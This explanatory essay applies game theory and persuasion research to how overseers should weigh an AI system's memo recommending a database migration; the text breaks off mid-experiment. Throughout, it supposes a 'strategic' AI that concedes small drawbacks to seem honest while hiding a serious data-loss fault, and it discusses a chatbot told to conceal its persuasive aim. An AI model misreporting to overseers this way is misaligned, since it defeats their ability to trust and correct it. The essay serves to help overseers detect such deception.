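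Strategic advisers keep their lists of drawbacks short, because a long list hurts their case even when the listener believes every word. In equilibrium (when nobody could do better by changing their own behaviour), all the short lists they use persuade equally well. If one persuaded better, strategic advisers would switch to it until listeners trusted it less.

The listener should therefore ignore how many drawbacks a short list contains. One drawback instead of two means fewer faults if the adviser is honest but more hidden faults if the adviser is strategic, and in equilibrium these effects on the listener's opinion cancel out. The listener can still use the favourable arguments, since both kinds of adviser want to show all of them. The published version, Dziuda (2011), also titled *Strategic argumentation*, keeps these results and adds that a biased adviser persuades the listener only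 by showing enough favourable arguments.

### Working out the discount for the migration

Suppose the overseers know that six arguments favour finishing the migration and that between one and six count against it, with each number equally likely. The plan's quality is the share of all the arguments that favour it. With one argument against it, the quality is six out of seven, or 0.86.

| Drawbacks that exist | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
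|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the plan | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The six values add up to 3.92, so the average quality is 0.65. If half of the AI systems that write such memos are strategic, we can picture twelve memos, one from an honest system and one from a strategic system for each column of the table.

1. Every honest system has at least one drawback to report, so a memo that concedes nothing must come from a strategic system. It tells the overseers nothing about how many drawbacks there are, and their estimate should be the average, 0.65.
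2. Suppose all six strategic systems concede exactly one drawback. Seven memos now show one drawback, including the memo from the honest system that has only one. The average quality of these seven plans is (3.92 + 0.86) / 7 = 0.68. But a memo with two drawbacks could then come only from an honest system, so the overseers would believe it and estimate 0.75. Strategic systems would start conceding two.
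3. Suppose the strategic systems concede either one or two. Eight memos now show one or two drawbacks, six of them strategic and two honest. The average quality is (3.92 + 0.86 + 0.75) / 8 = 0.69.
4. Conceding three doesn't pay. A system that shows three drawbacks has at least three, so the quality of its plan is at most 0.67. Only honest systems send such a memo, and the overseers can take it at face value.

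The overseers' estimate should therefore be 0.69, whether the memo concedes one drawback or two. The estimate is the same in both cases only if strategic systems write the two kinds of memo in the right proportion. For example, those with at least two drawbacks could concede two about 15 per cent of the time and one the rest of the time.

The same reasoning gives Dziuda's equilibrium condition. Let *R* be the number of favourable arguments, *L* the number of drawbacks that exist, *q* the quality, *s* the share of strategic advisers and *λ* the most drawbacks a strategic adviser will concede. P stands for a probability and E for an average, both for the given *R*. Then

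*R* / (*R* + *λ*) = [*s* · E(*q*) + (1 − *s*) · P(*L* ≤ *λ*) · E(*q* | *L* ≤ *λ*)] / [*s* + (1 − *s*) · P(*L* ≤ *λ*)]

The left side is the quality of a plan with exactly *λ* drawbacks. The right side is the average quality of the plans behind all reports that show *λ* drawbacks or fewer. Those reports come from every strategic adviser and from the honest advisers whose plans have that few drawbacks. If the left side were larger, a strategic adviser would gain by conceding slightly more. Dziuda treats arguments as continuous, so the two sides can be exactly equal. With whole arguments, *λ* is the largest number for which the left side is at least as large as the right. For the migration, *λ* = 2 gives 0.75 on the left and (0.5 × 0.653 + 0.5 × 0.333 × 0.804) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.333) = 0.69 on the right. With *λ* = 3, the left side falls to 0.67 and the right side is still 0.69, so three is too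 many.

In the continuous version, a report with no drawbacks persuades as well as one with a few, because only some strategic advisers send it. In the migration case, however, such a report reveals that the adviser is strategic, because every system has some drawback that an honest adviser would report.

These figures show that the right discount depends on how many concessions a memo makes. The overseers should take 0.17 off the face value of a memo with one concession, 0.06 off a memo with two, and nothing off a memo with three. Even with the right discount, conceding slightly raises the estimate for the strategic system's plan, from 0.65 to 0.69.

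### Mistakes that remain after the right discount

A rational estimate is right on average but can be wrong about any particular memo. If the overseers will finish the migration only when its quality is at least 0.7, they will reject an honest system's plan that has one drawback and a true quality of 0.86. Dziuda calls this a skeptic mistake. Everyone would have preferred approval, including the honest adviser, who could do nothing to secure it. If the overseers require only 0.65, they will approve a strategic system's plan that has six drawbacks and a true quality of 0.50.

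Overseers who discount correctly can therefore avoid being fooled on average but still be unable to tell an honest memo with one concession from a strategic one. Only longer lists of drawbacks help them tell the two apart, because a memo with three or more must be honest.

The theory also seems at odds with the experiments on salespeople, in which customers trusted the seller more after an admission. Dziuda suggests an explanation. If a few naive listeners take every report at face value, strategic advisers have an extra reason to send reports that mention no drawbacks. Reports that mention drawbacks then come more often from honest advisers, so a rational listener should find them more credible. But this depends on how the naive listeners behave. If many of them reward even a minor admission, as the jeans shoppers did, persuaders have more reason to concede something, which would make concessions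 a worse sign of honesty.

### What the overseers need to know

The calculation uses two numbers that a reader can't get from the memo. One is the share of AI systems that are strategic. The table shows the effect of changing only that share.

| Share of strategic systems | Drawbacks a strategic system concedes | Estimate after one concession |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | One | 0.78 |
| 50% | One or two | 0.69 |
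| 80% | One, two or three | 0.66 |

Most of the discount comes as the share of strategic systems rises from zero to 50 per cent, so overseers need a precise estimate of that share only if they think such systems are rare. A company that believes 10 per cent of systems are strategic when the true figure is 50 per cent will overrate a plan with one concession by about 0.09.

The table also illustrates Dziuda's finding that strategic advisers concede less when they are rarer. When most advisers are honest, a short list of drawbacks is usually genuine, so a strategic adviser can seem honest while conceding very little. Each strategic adviser persuades more often, but listeners are better off overall because they meet fewer of them. An AI system with an excellent reputation may therefore have the least need to admit serious drawbacks.

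The discount also depends on how many drawbacks the listener expects a migration to have. Suppose half of the systems are strategic. If a migration never has more than three drawbacks, the listener's estimate after a memo with one concession should be 0.78. If it can have as many as twelve, the estimate should be 0.57. Raising the maximum from three to twelve changes the estimate more than raising the share of strategic systems from 10 to 80 per cent. Overseers who consider only whether the AI system is honest could get the discount badly wrong, even if they are right about its honesty.

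Listeners need to know how much the number of arguments varies, as well as the usual number. Dziuda shows that listeners make better decisions as they become more certain how many arguments there are, and that in the limit the speaker reveals all of them. Suppose overseers who have managed many migrations know that this one has either three or four drawbacks, which is the same average as before. They would know that a strategic system conceding only one or two was withholding some, so it has to concede three. The overseers then estimate the plan's quality at 0.64, when the true quality is either 0.67 or 0.60. With the original range, they could estimate 0.69 for a plan worth 0.50.

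Gao reached a similar result for advisers who hold large datasets: they can mislead a listener more when the listener is less sure how much data they began with. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) considers an expert who commits publicly to an experiment but may later disclose further findings selectively. Here too, the expert's credibility depends partly on how uncertain the listener is about the expert's capacity. If the overseers order one test and the AI system could run fifty others in an afternoon, they should worry that it will disclose those results selectively.

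Because of this, a listener may do better with an adviser who knows less. Dziuda compares large newspapers, which have so much material that they can slant the news by omission, with small ones that report only the main stories. Readers know roughly what to expect from a small newspaper, so they notice more easily when something is missing. A less informed adviser also gives a less precise picture. In Dziuda's model the listener prefers such an adviser if the loss of precision is small enough, and accepts a larger loss when strategic advisers are more common. For the migration, this could favour a simple program that runs the same twenty checks every time over a system that can investigate anything. But Dziuda proved the result under restrictive assumptions about how advisers get their arguments, and the program would not help if its twenty checks didn't cover lost data.

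The overseers have also assumed that a strategic system wants to finish the migration. If it might equally want to stop, they can't tell which arguments it is hiding. Dziuda finds that listeners in this position should ignore a short report. A report with many arguments on one side is still useful, because only an honest adviser or one biased towards that side would send it.

*Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) shows that giving overseers more information about an adviser's motives can backfire when the adviser adapts. In its model, a seller tells buyers about the objects on sale in order to steer them towards the more profitable ones. If a rule forces the seller to reveal the profits, steering no longer works and the seller may stop telling buyers about the objects at all. A memo about a single project leaves nothing to steer overseers towards, but an AI system that reports on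 many projects could have a similar reason to withhold information.

### Two advisers who want opposite things

A listener who lacks these numbers might get a second adviser with the opposite aim. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985, published 1986) studied whether such competition brings out all the relevant facts. Suppose a second AI system gains if the company cancels the migration. It will report every drawback it can find, while the first system reports every advantage. The overseers can combine the two lists to judge the plan's quality without estimating anyone's honesty.

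Milgrom and Roberts found that competition doesn't always help in this way. A sophisticated listener who knows the subject and the advisers' preferences may not need it, because scepticism alone can make an adviser disclose the facts, as in the example of the ten tests. For an unsophisticated or poorly informed listener, competition isn't generally enough. But if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, the listener needs less knowledge and sophistication. Opposed advisers are therefore most useful to overseers who couldn't work out the right discount themselves. This is also part of the case for having AI systems debate each other.

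The method fails if the second system doesn't know about the drawbacks. In Shin (1994), *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, an arbitrator decides how much a defendant should pay a plaintiff, relying on what the two sides submit. Every submission is verifiable, but the arbitrator doesn't know how good each side's information is. The unravelling argument then fails, because a side that stays silent may simply have no information. Shin shows that the arbitrator can still follow a fairly simple rule, which should depend on how well informed the two sides are likely to be. If only the first AI system has seen the test results, the second system's silence about lost data is weak evidence that the data is safe. The overseers would have to give both systems access to the tests before relying on their rivalry.

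### When the content of an admission matters

In Dziuda's model, a drawback is just one more argument on the other side. Real admissions can also change what the listener thinks of the other facts. Bhui and Gershman (2020), in *Paradoxical Effects of Persuasive Messages*, use Bayesian reasoning, which revises a belief according to how likely the evidence would be under each explanation. In their account, a sign, good or bad, is weaker evidence when something else could have produced it.

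Bhui and Gershman's main example is the car rental company Avis, which advertised in the 1960s that it was only number two and therefore tried harder. Coming second usually suggests worse service. But if the leading company is popular because it spends more on advertising, its popularity is weaker evidence of better service. They tested this with a story about two fictional companies. After reading a similar slogan, 65 per cent of participants said they were more likely to choose the second company. Among those told that both companies advertised about equally, 55 per cent did.

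If the AI system attributes a migration's delay to double-checking, and late migrations really are more careful, the overseers should think better of this migration, even without trusting the system more. But they would have to verify that late migrations are more careful, as well as that this one was late, because the delay is a good sign only if that link holds.

Bhui and Gershman also applied the idea to online reviews, using a calculation much like the one for the migration. A genuine rating matches the product's true quality, from one to five stars. A fake rating is five stars 80 per cent of the time and four stars otherwise, whatever the quality. If 10 per cent of ratings are fake, a five-star rating has a 31 per cent chance of being fake, compared with 10 per cent for a four-star rating and zero for a three-star rating. Their formula gives the following estimates of true quality.

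| Share of fake ratings | Estimate after five stars | Estimate after four stars |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| 25% | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 3.4 | 3.5 |

If enough ratings are fake, a five-star rating is a worse sign of quality than a four-star one. This makes it rational to suspect that something is too good to be true, and it explains why a persuader might avoid a perfect score. But the fakers in this model, unlike Dziuda's advisers, don't adapt. Sensible fakers would switch to four stars as soon as buyers trusted four-star ratings more.

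Bhui and Gershman then asked people to imagine buying earbuds from a website with mostly three-star, mostly four-star or mostly five-star reviews. Each extra star raised people's interest in buying by about 29 points on a scale from −100 to 100. When they learned that the website also made the earbuds, and so had more reason to tolerate fake reviews, each extra star raised it by about 20 points. The people whose interest fell most also tended to become more suspicious of the reviews. Of the 852 participants, 142 were at least sometimes less interested when the rating was higher. On average, people adjusted in the direction the theory predicts, but the experiment had no true share of fake reviews, so it can't show whether they adjusted by the right amount.

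Weak favourable arguments can also backfire. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) describes a listener who suspects that the speaker has an agenda and would have used strong evidence if there were any. The listener then takes weak evidence as a sign that no strong evidence exists. If the best of the AI system's six reasons is that staff have learned to use the new database, the overseers should wonder why it has no stronger reason.

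### Would the discount work on a real memo?

Dziuda assumes that an honest adviser reports everything automatically, but a well-meaning AI system might consider how the overseers will react. The honest system with one drawback has a plan worth 0.86, but the overseers will estimate 0.69, so it has a reason to try to raise their estimate. Dziuda shows that such an adviser still does best by reporting everything, because no truthful report would lead to a higher estimate. In the example, leaving out the only drawback would lower the estimate to 0.65. This result relies on the overseers applying the right discount. If they overreacted to concessions, a well-meaning system could have a reason to hide one.

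When 99 per cent of systems in the worked example are strategic, they have almost no incentive to concede a drawback, because doing so raises the overseers' estimate only from 0.653 to 0.654. But Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, found that advisers can reveal unfavourable evidence even when all of them are strategic. Jiang's example is a hedge fund manager who can hide the early part of a trading record but can't leave out individual weeks. The manager may include some poor early weeks because investors would be even more suspicious of a shorter record. Showing bad results therefore doesn't prove that honest advisers are common, or that this adviser is honest.

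The rule that advisers can't lie matters more. The overseers can rely on the six favourable arguments only because they can check each of them. If the AI system could invent arguments, a strategic system would invent as many as it needed, and the overseers would learn very little from the number of arguments. It could also make up a harmless drawback if it had no real one to concede. *Verification Required* (2026) sets up persuasion games for AI in which the sender may omit or fabricate information and the receiver can check some of it. In one version, checking takes little effort but is unreliable, and the sender loses more by disclosing the key facts, so it has a stronger incentive to omit them. A sender whose claims are checked can therefore still deceive the receiver, but in a different way.

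The assumption that all arguments count equally fits the migration worst, because the lost data matters far more than the three-week delay. Gao drops the division into equally weighted good and bad arguments and lets the listener learn from the whole pattern of evidence. Strategic advisers then leave out observations until what remains looks like the complete evidence for a better case. An AI system that did this would write the memo an honest system would write about a sound migration, including the kind of small problems sound migrations usually have, such as the three-week delay.

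How much this matters depends on how serious the hidden fault is. Suppose the lost data counts against the plan as heavily as ten ordinary drawbacks. With the delay, that makes eleven against six, and the plan's quality is 0.35. The overseers' estimate of 0.69 would then be far too high, even though they calculated it correctly, because they assumed that a plan could never be worse than 0.50.

Overseers can allow separately for serious faults that a memo leaves out. Suppose half of all migrations have a serious fault, half of AI systems are strategic, and strategic systems always hide a serious fault while honest ones always report it. In four typical cases, one memo reports a serious fault and three don't. Of those three migrations, two have no serious fault and one has a fault that a strategic system hid. After reading a memo that admits only a three-week delay, overseers should still think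 there is a one-in-three chance of a serious fault.

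## Do people who know of a bias correct for it by the right amount?

People who know that something has biased them do not reliably correct for it by the right amount. Even if overseers worked out how much to discount the memo, they would have to apply that discount to an opinion they had already formed, and they can't tell how much of that opinion came from the sentence about the delay. Psychologists call this kind of adjustment "correction".

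Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke reviewed the early experiments in 1994. When researchers drew people's attention to a biasing influence, the bias disappeared in some studies, while in others people adjusted too little, too much or not at all (passage quoted in Econlib, 2010). For example, people who have kindness in mind tend to rate someone else as kinder. When they realise the idea came to mind for an arbitrary reason, they often overcorrect and rate the person as less kind than they normally would.

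Econlib suggests that economists might take this mixture of errors as evidence that people are rational, presumably because the errors balance out. But a company deciding about one migration makes only one of those errors, with nothing to offset it. In the experiments on biased advice, people also tend to correct too little, so the errors don't fully balance out even across many decisions.

### What correction takes

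*Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998) describes a model of correction that Petty and Wegener had developed over the previous few years. The model has four requirements in the case of the memo.

1. The overseer has to look for possible biases, which takes motivation and attention.
2. The overseer has to find one, such as the trust that the admission produced.
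3. The overseer needs a belief about which way it pushed and how far.
4. The overseer has to want to undo that push and be able to.

Thinking hard about the migration doesn't guarantee any of this, because an overseer can study every argument in the memo without asking how its tone affected them. An overseer who does ask can still misjudge the size of that effect. Suppose an overseer would have rated the plan 60 out of 100 if the memo had contained no concessions.

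| What the admission did to the rating | What the overseer thinks it did | Rating after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Added 10 | Added nothing | 70 |
| Added 10 | Added 5 | 65 |
| Added 10 | Added 10 | 60 |
| Added 10 | Added 20 | 50 |
| Added nothing | Added 10 | 50 |

In the last row, the overseer creates a bias by trying to remove one. Petty and colleagues found that students at Ohio State University did this in experiments. The students read a speech proposing that everyone should have to pass a set of exams before graduating. In an interview beforehand, the speaker had either praised Ohio State's students or called them less mature than those at the University of Michigan, a rival. The experimenters asked half of the students not to let their feelings about the speaker affect their opinion of the exams.

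In the first experiment, with 120 students, those who did not receive this request favoured the exams more after reading the likeable speaker. Among those who did, the difference disappeared and even reversed slightly. The request did not make students examine the arguments more closely, since strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones by about the same amount with or without it. Correcting for a bias and checking the arguments therefore seem to be separate tasks, and an overseer could do one and neglect the other.

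The second experiment, with 56 students, compared careful readers with distracted ones. The careful readers learned that the exams could start the following year. The distracted readers learned that the exams were ten years off, and had to remember a seven-digit number while reading. Without the request, the distracted readers favoured the exams much more when they liked the speaker than when they disliked him or her (12.1 against 6.0 on a scale from −16 to 16). The speaker made little difference to the careful readers (9.0 against 8.4). The request changed both groups' opinions in much the same way, so the careful readers corrected for an influence that had barely affected them and ended up more persuaded by the speaker they disliked. There were only about seven students in each condition, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

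If overseers react similarly, telling them to ignore the memo's frankness could help those who had only skimmed it, but could lead those who had checked all six reasons to rate a sound plan too low.

People may also refuse to correct for a bias. Partway through the second experiment, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State, and the researchers analysed the later sessions separately. Students in those sessions reported making less effort to set aside their feelings about the speaker, and the request had no effect on them. Petty and colleagues suggest that people may not correct for a strong dislike that seems justified to them. An overseer who is still angry about an AI system's last failure may not correct for that anger either.

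### When people know which way the push went

People who know the direction of a bias may not correct for it even partially. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. Each question came with a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestions came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and others that the person wanted them to answer too low. The rest read that the numbers were random, or that someone might have been trying to influence them one way or another.

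The suggestions pulled the students' answers strongly up or down, even though accurate answers improved their chances of winning $100, and none of the warnings made a reliable difference. Cain and a colleague had not written up the experiment for publication, so it deserves less weight than the others here. But it fits a large body of research on anchoring, the tendency for judgments to stay close to whatever number people have just seen. When people don't know an answer, they build one from the information in front of them. In one mock trial that Cain describes, the plaintiff's lawyer suggested damages of either $15 million to $50 million or $50 million to $150 million. The median awards were $15 million and $50 million, although the judge had said that lawyers' recommendations were not evidence.

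The memo contains no suggested rating, but it gives overseers an initial impression of a sound project that is three weeks late. They might adjust that impression downwards and still be far from concluding that records have lost data.

### Does a warning in advance help?

Researchers have also studied forewarning, in which people learn before a message arrives that someone will try to persuade them, or what position the message will argue for. Wood and Quinn pooled these experiments in *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (2003), separating opinions measured between the warning and the message from those measured after the message. The table shows the difference in opinion between warned and unwarned people, in standard deviations. A positive number means that the warning moved people towards the persuader's position.

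| When researchers measured opinions | All main studies | Topic mattered to people | Topic mattered less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 0.37 | −0.31 | 0.07 |
| After the message | −0.38 | −0.92 | −0.01 |

The overall figures come from 20 studies for before the message and 17 for after it. The other columns use only studies that varied how much the topic mattered, for example by saying that a new university policy would start soon or years later. There were three of these for before the message and six for after it, so the other columns don't average to the overall figures.

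After hearing the message, warned people agreed with it less than unwarned people did, especially when they had something at stake. They seem to have prepared arguments against it. People who were asked to write down their thoughts before the message resisted it strongly (−0.64), while an unrelated task between the warning and the message removed the warning's effect. Warnings that mentioned an intention to persuade had about the same effect as those that gave only the topic and the persuader's position.

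It is harder to explain why people move towards the persuader's position before the message arrives. Wood and Quinn think that people shift early to avoid feeling gullible later. The shift was large when the persuader was an expert (0.71) and absent when it was someone like themselves (−0.04), and it disappeared if people learned that the message was not coming. Overseers who hear that a highly persuasive AI system is about to send them a memo might therefore move towards its position before they open it, although people with a stake in the topic tended to become more resistant instead.

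The studies measured whether people agreed, often on questions of opinion such as whether a university should introduce exams. They did not compare people's conclusions with a correct answer, so they do not show whether resistance made those conclusions more accurate. Preparing counterarguments would make people resist a sound message as well as a misleading one.

The meta-analyses also provide little evidence about concessions. Wood and Quinn included only messages that argued against what people already believed, and excluded studies whose messages contained arguments on both sides. A warned overseer might use the admitted delay as a ready-made argument for cancelling and give it more weight than it deserves.

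### Advisers who reveal what they stand to gain

Some experiments have measured accuracy directly in conflicts of interest, where an adviser gains if the listener gets the answer wrong. The usual remedy is to make the adviser disclose the conflict so that listeners can allow for it.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this remedy in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. According to Cain's dissertation, which has the same main title, 147 students took part in a game about estimating the value of the coins in six jars. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Listeners read an adviser's suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. They earned $5 for an estimate within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse one, and nothing if they were more than $5 off.

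Some advisers earned the same as their listener. Others earned more the more their listener overestimated, from $1 for an overestimate of at least 50 cents to $5.50 for one of more than $5. Half of the listeners whose advisers had this conflict of interest read a note about it, in large bold type, directly under the adviser's suggestion.

| What the adviser earned money for | Adviser's private estimate | Adviser's suggestion | Listener's estimate | Listener's average error | Listener's pay per jar |
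|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, disclosed | $15.62 | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| A high estimate, undisclosed | $16.79 | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $16.95 | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

When advisers disclosed their conflict of interest, the average gap between their suggestions and listeners' estimates grew by about $2.50, although that increase could have been chance. But the advisers' suggestions rose by $4, more than the extra discount, and listeners made larger errors than those who knew nothing about the conflict.

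The jars in the experiment held $18.16 on average, and students with no reason to exaggerate guessed too low. The inflated advice therefore happened to bring the listeners' average estimate close to the truth, although their individual errors grew. Cain acknowledges that discounting the advice could lead a listener away from the right answer.

A second study in the dissertation avoids most of this problem. In it, 261 people estimated or advised on the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each listener kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers suggested prices about $31,000 above their own private estimates when the conflict was secret, and about $52,000 above when they had to disclose it. Listeners took about $11,000 off the suggested prices when the conflict was secret and about $26,000 off when it was disclosed.

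Listeners therefore removed about half of the exaggeration when the conflict was disclosed, up from about a third when it was not. But the exaggeration that remained rose from about $20,000 to $26,000. Listeners earned 87 cents a house with disclosure, compared with $1.37 without it and $1.86 when there was no conflict.

### Why advisers exaggerate more after a disclosure

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested two explanations. One is that advisers expect a warned listener to discount their advice, so they inflate it to compensate. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has had fair warning.

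Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, report strong evidence for moral licensing, since participants judged biased advice less unethical when a disclosure came first. The evidence for deliberate inflation was more mixed. Many advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group held back because they expected listeners to dismiss advice that looked too extreme. Loewenstein and colleagues also note that the inflation is a little odd, because an adviser who gains from exaggerating and feels no restraint about it should have exaggerated as much as possible from the start.

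It is unclear whether an AI system would show anything like moral licensing, but inflation requires only a persuader that expects a discount and wants to offset it. A strategic system that expected its overseers to discount the memo could add a seventh reason for continuing. Overseers who had based their discount on its earlier memos would then be correcting for a bias that had since changed.

Another of the 2011 studies gave listeners a second, unbiased adviser. People took conflicted advice almost at face value when they heard it on its own, with or without a disclosure, but gave it less weight when they also heard unconflicted advice. Loewenstein and colleagues add that the second adviser seemed to help only when listeners knew which adviser had the conflict, received both opinions at once, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. The memo would not meet the last condition,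 because every sentence in it is true.

People may follow advice even when they distrust it. In experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, people chose between two dice, one of which had prizes worth more than twice as much on average. Some advisers would get a prize only if the person chose the worse die. When these advisers recommended that die, 52 per cent of people complied if they did not know about the conflict of interest, and 81 per cent complied if the adviser disclosed it. People told by the adviser trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to accept it, partly because refusing would have implied that the adviser was corrupt. They were far less likely to comply when someone else secretly told them about the conflict.

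Overseers may feel less awkward about offending an AI system than about offending a person. But the system's developers or the manager who chose it may be in the room, and questioning one of its frank admissions could feel like accusing them.

### Can feedback, punishment or reputation fix it?

Other researchers replied that the coin and house experiments left out conditions that keep advisers honest in ordinary life. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners got feedback over many rounds and advisers could build reputations. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice. Sah found that disclosure reduced bias where professional norms put the client first, as in medicine.

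Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments made the bias unrealistically easy to see. Koch and Schmidt told advisers a narrow range in which the true value lay, and many gave advice outside it. When listeners learned the true value, they could tell that the adviser had lied. In Church and Kuang's experiment, a listener only had to opt for punishment, and the system automatically fined whoever had given bad advice. Church and Kuang acknowledged that in many real settings nobody can tell whether advice turned out badly because of bias or bad luck.

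In the coin and house experiments, an inflated suggestion could have been an honest mistake. Cain and Banker argue that this is true of most real conflicts of interest, and that much of the bias is unintentional. A doctor with ties to a drug company may sincerely believe that the company's drug is best.

This is a strong objection to applying the favourable results to medicine, but Cain helped run the experiments being criticised, and they gave listeners little chance to learn, with feedback on only three of the six jars and two of the four houses. The feedback did not help them, but Cain warns against concluding much from so few rounds and accepts that disclosure could help experienced listeners such as institutional investors.

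Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* tested reputation with 72 participants. It also used jars of coins, whose value is so hard to judge that a wrong estimate doesn't prove someone lied. Advisers estimated the value of two jars from photographs. They earned 75 cents each time a listener picked them as an adviser, and another 50 cents if that listener then chose a particular jar. Listeners rated their advisers with stars that later listeners could see.

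When listeners knew about the conflict of interest, advisers valued a jar about 52 cents higher if it paid them, but there was little difference when the conflict was secret. Given the same pair of valuations, listeners who knew were also about 12 percentage points more likely to choose the jar that paid the adviser.

Reputation can therefore restrain an adviser who has an excuse available, though Cain and Banker's objection might suggest otherwise. But disclosure seems to have removed that restraint. Deck and Tracy caution that their advisers earned most of their money from being chosen, so a larger conflict might have outweighed concern for reputation. Their listeners also learned the exact value of the jar they chose and the approximate value of the other, whereas overseers who finish a migration don't find out what would have happened if they had cancelled it.

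### When the bias is in what the memo leaves out

A listener who thinks a suggestion of $24 is $6 too high can write down $18. Overseers can't adjust the memo's claims this way, because the claims are true. Instead, they have to remove whatever extra trust the admission gave them, which is roughly what the mock jurors did after the prosecutor called the defendant's admission a trick. They also have to allow for faults that the memo doesn't mention.

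People can't work out the size of that second adjustment by introspection, because it depends on how many faults migrations tend to have and how many AI systems would hide them, as the economists' calculations showed. The house buyers knew roughly what a house could cost, but an overseer who has never heard of the tests for lost data may not think of lost data at all, and would then allow too little for it however suspicious the memo made them.

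Overseers could also adjust the wrong judgment. An overseer who learns that the admission is strategic might decide that the delay doesn't matter, or dismiss the six reasons instead of checking them. Either reaction would feel like correcting for the bias but wouldn't help the overseer discover the lost data.

Feedback would probably teach overseers less than it taught Koch and Schmidt's listeners. False advice can fall outside the range of possible values and expose the adviser, whereas a strategic concession usually turns out to be true. If overseers find out about the lost data, the AI system can say it thought the fault was too minor to mention. That might be true, just as a doctor can sincerely misjudge a drug, so overseers have to allow for unmentioned faults even when they are confident that the system is honest.

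## Does knowing that an AI means to persuade, or has been wrong, protect people?

People get some protection from knowing that an AI system means to persuade them. Knowing that it has often been wrong also helps, but mostly when someone shows them the right answers. The experiments on disclosed conflicts of interest used human advisers, who may feel guilty about misleading someone. Researchers have since tested similar questions with chatbots, which can argue for either side of almost anything.

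The people overseeing the migration could have either kind of knowledge. They might hear from the company's engineers that the AI system has instructions to get the project finished, or remember that its last four forecasts were wrong.

### Telling people what a chatbot is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 adults in the UK discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot. They instructed the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, to win support for the policy with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The survey described the conversation as outreach from a campaign. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

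All participants talked to the same chatbot but saw different notices. One group saw none. A second group saw a card and a banner saying that they were talking to an AI. A third group saw the same card and banner, a warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, and the text of those instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
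|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no detectable difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. People probably already knew they were talking to an AI. Among those who saw no label, 98 per cent said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5 per cent wrongly remembered seeing a label.

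Earlier experiments had similar results. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report, Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Boissin and colleagues found that conversations were about equally persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human. These findings are relevant to regulation because the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers since August 2026 to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. They are less relevant to overseers, who already know who wrote the memo.

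Disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions roughly halved its effect. Compared with people who saw only the label, people who saw the full disclosure scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point measure of persuasion knowledge, based on whether they said they had noticed an attempt to influence them and could identify its strategies. They also reported more counterarguing (by 0.49 points) and found the conversation more manipulative (by 0.62), but they were not reliably angrier. About 15 per cent of them openly disagreed with the chatbot, twice the share in the other groups.

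This fits the forewarning research, in which warned people seemed to prepare arguments against a message. But participants answered the questions about counterarguing after giving their final opinion, so the experiment can't show that counterarguing caused the resistance.

### What the disclosure did not test

People who read the disclosure still moved 6.3 points towards the chatbot's position. Some may have missed the warning, since only 79 per cent remembered it. Others may have found the chatbot's evidence convincing, which would be reasonable if the evidence was sound.

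Like the forewarning studies, the experiment measured how far people's opinions moved, not whether those opinions became more accurate. No participant used a neutral chatbot with the same warning. The result therefore shows that warned participants resisted persuasion, but not that they could tell when they should.

The disclosure also revealed the chatbot's aim, its method and its orders to conceal that aim all at once, and the orders alone might put people off. An honest AI system whose overseers knew that its aim was to finish the migration would have no such orders to reveal, so the same kind of notice might affect those overseers less.

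The chatbot also had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it could not adjust its arguments in response. Human advisers in the coin and house experiments exaggerated more after a disclosure. A chatbot with that information might have argued more forcefully, or tried to seem fair by admitting a few points against the policy.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that a disclosure can mislead, because it depends on what the chatbot's operator reports. They could quote the chatbot's instructions because they had supplied them. If the AI system in the migration favours finishing because of how its developers trained it, there may be no instruction to quote, and the developers may not know about the preference.

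### An assistant that is always wrong

Overseers who don't know an AI system's aims might still learn from its record. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, such as whether a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its ten-day size on day 5 or day 9.

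They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was usually an AI assistant that the researchers had told what answer to defend. On the first four questions, the assistant defended the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The instructions said that the adviser might not always be correct.

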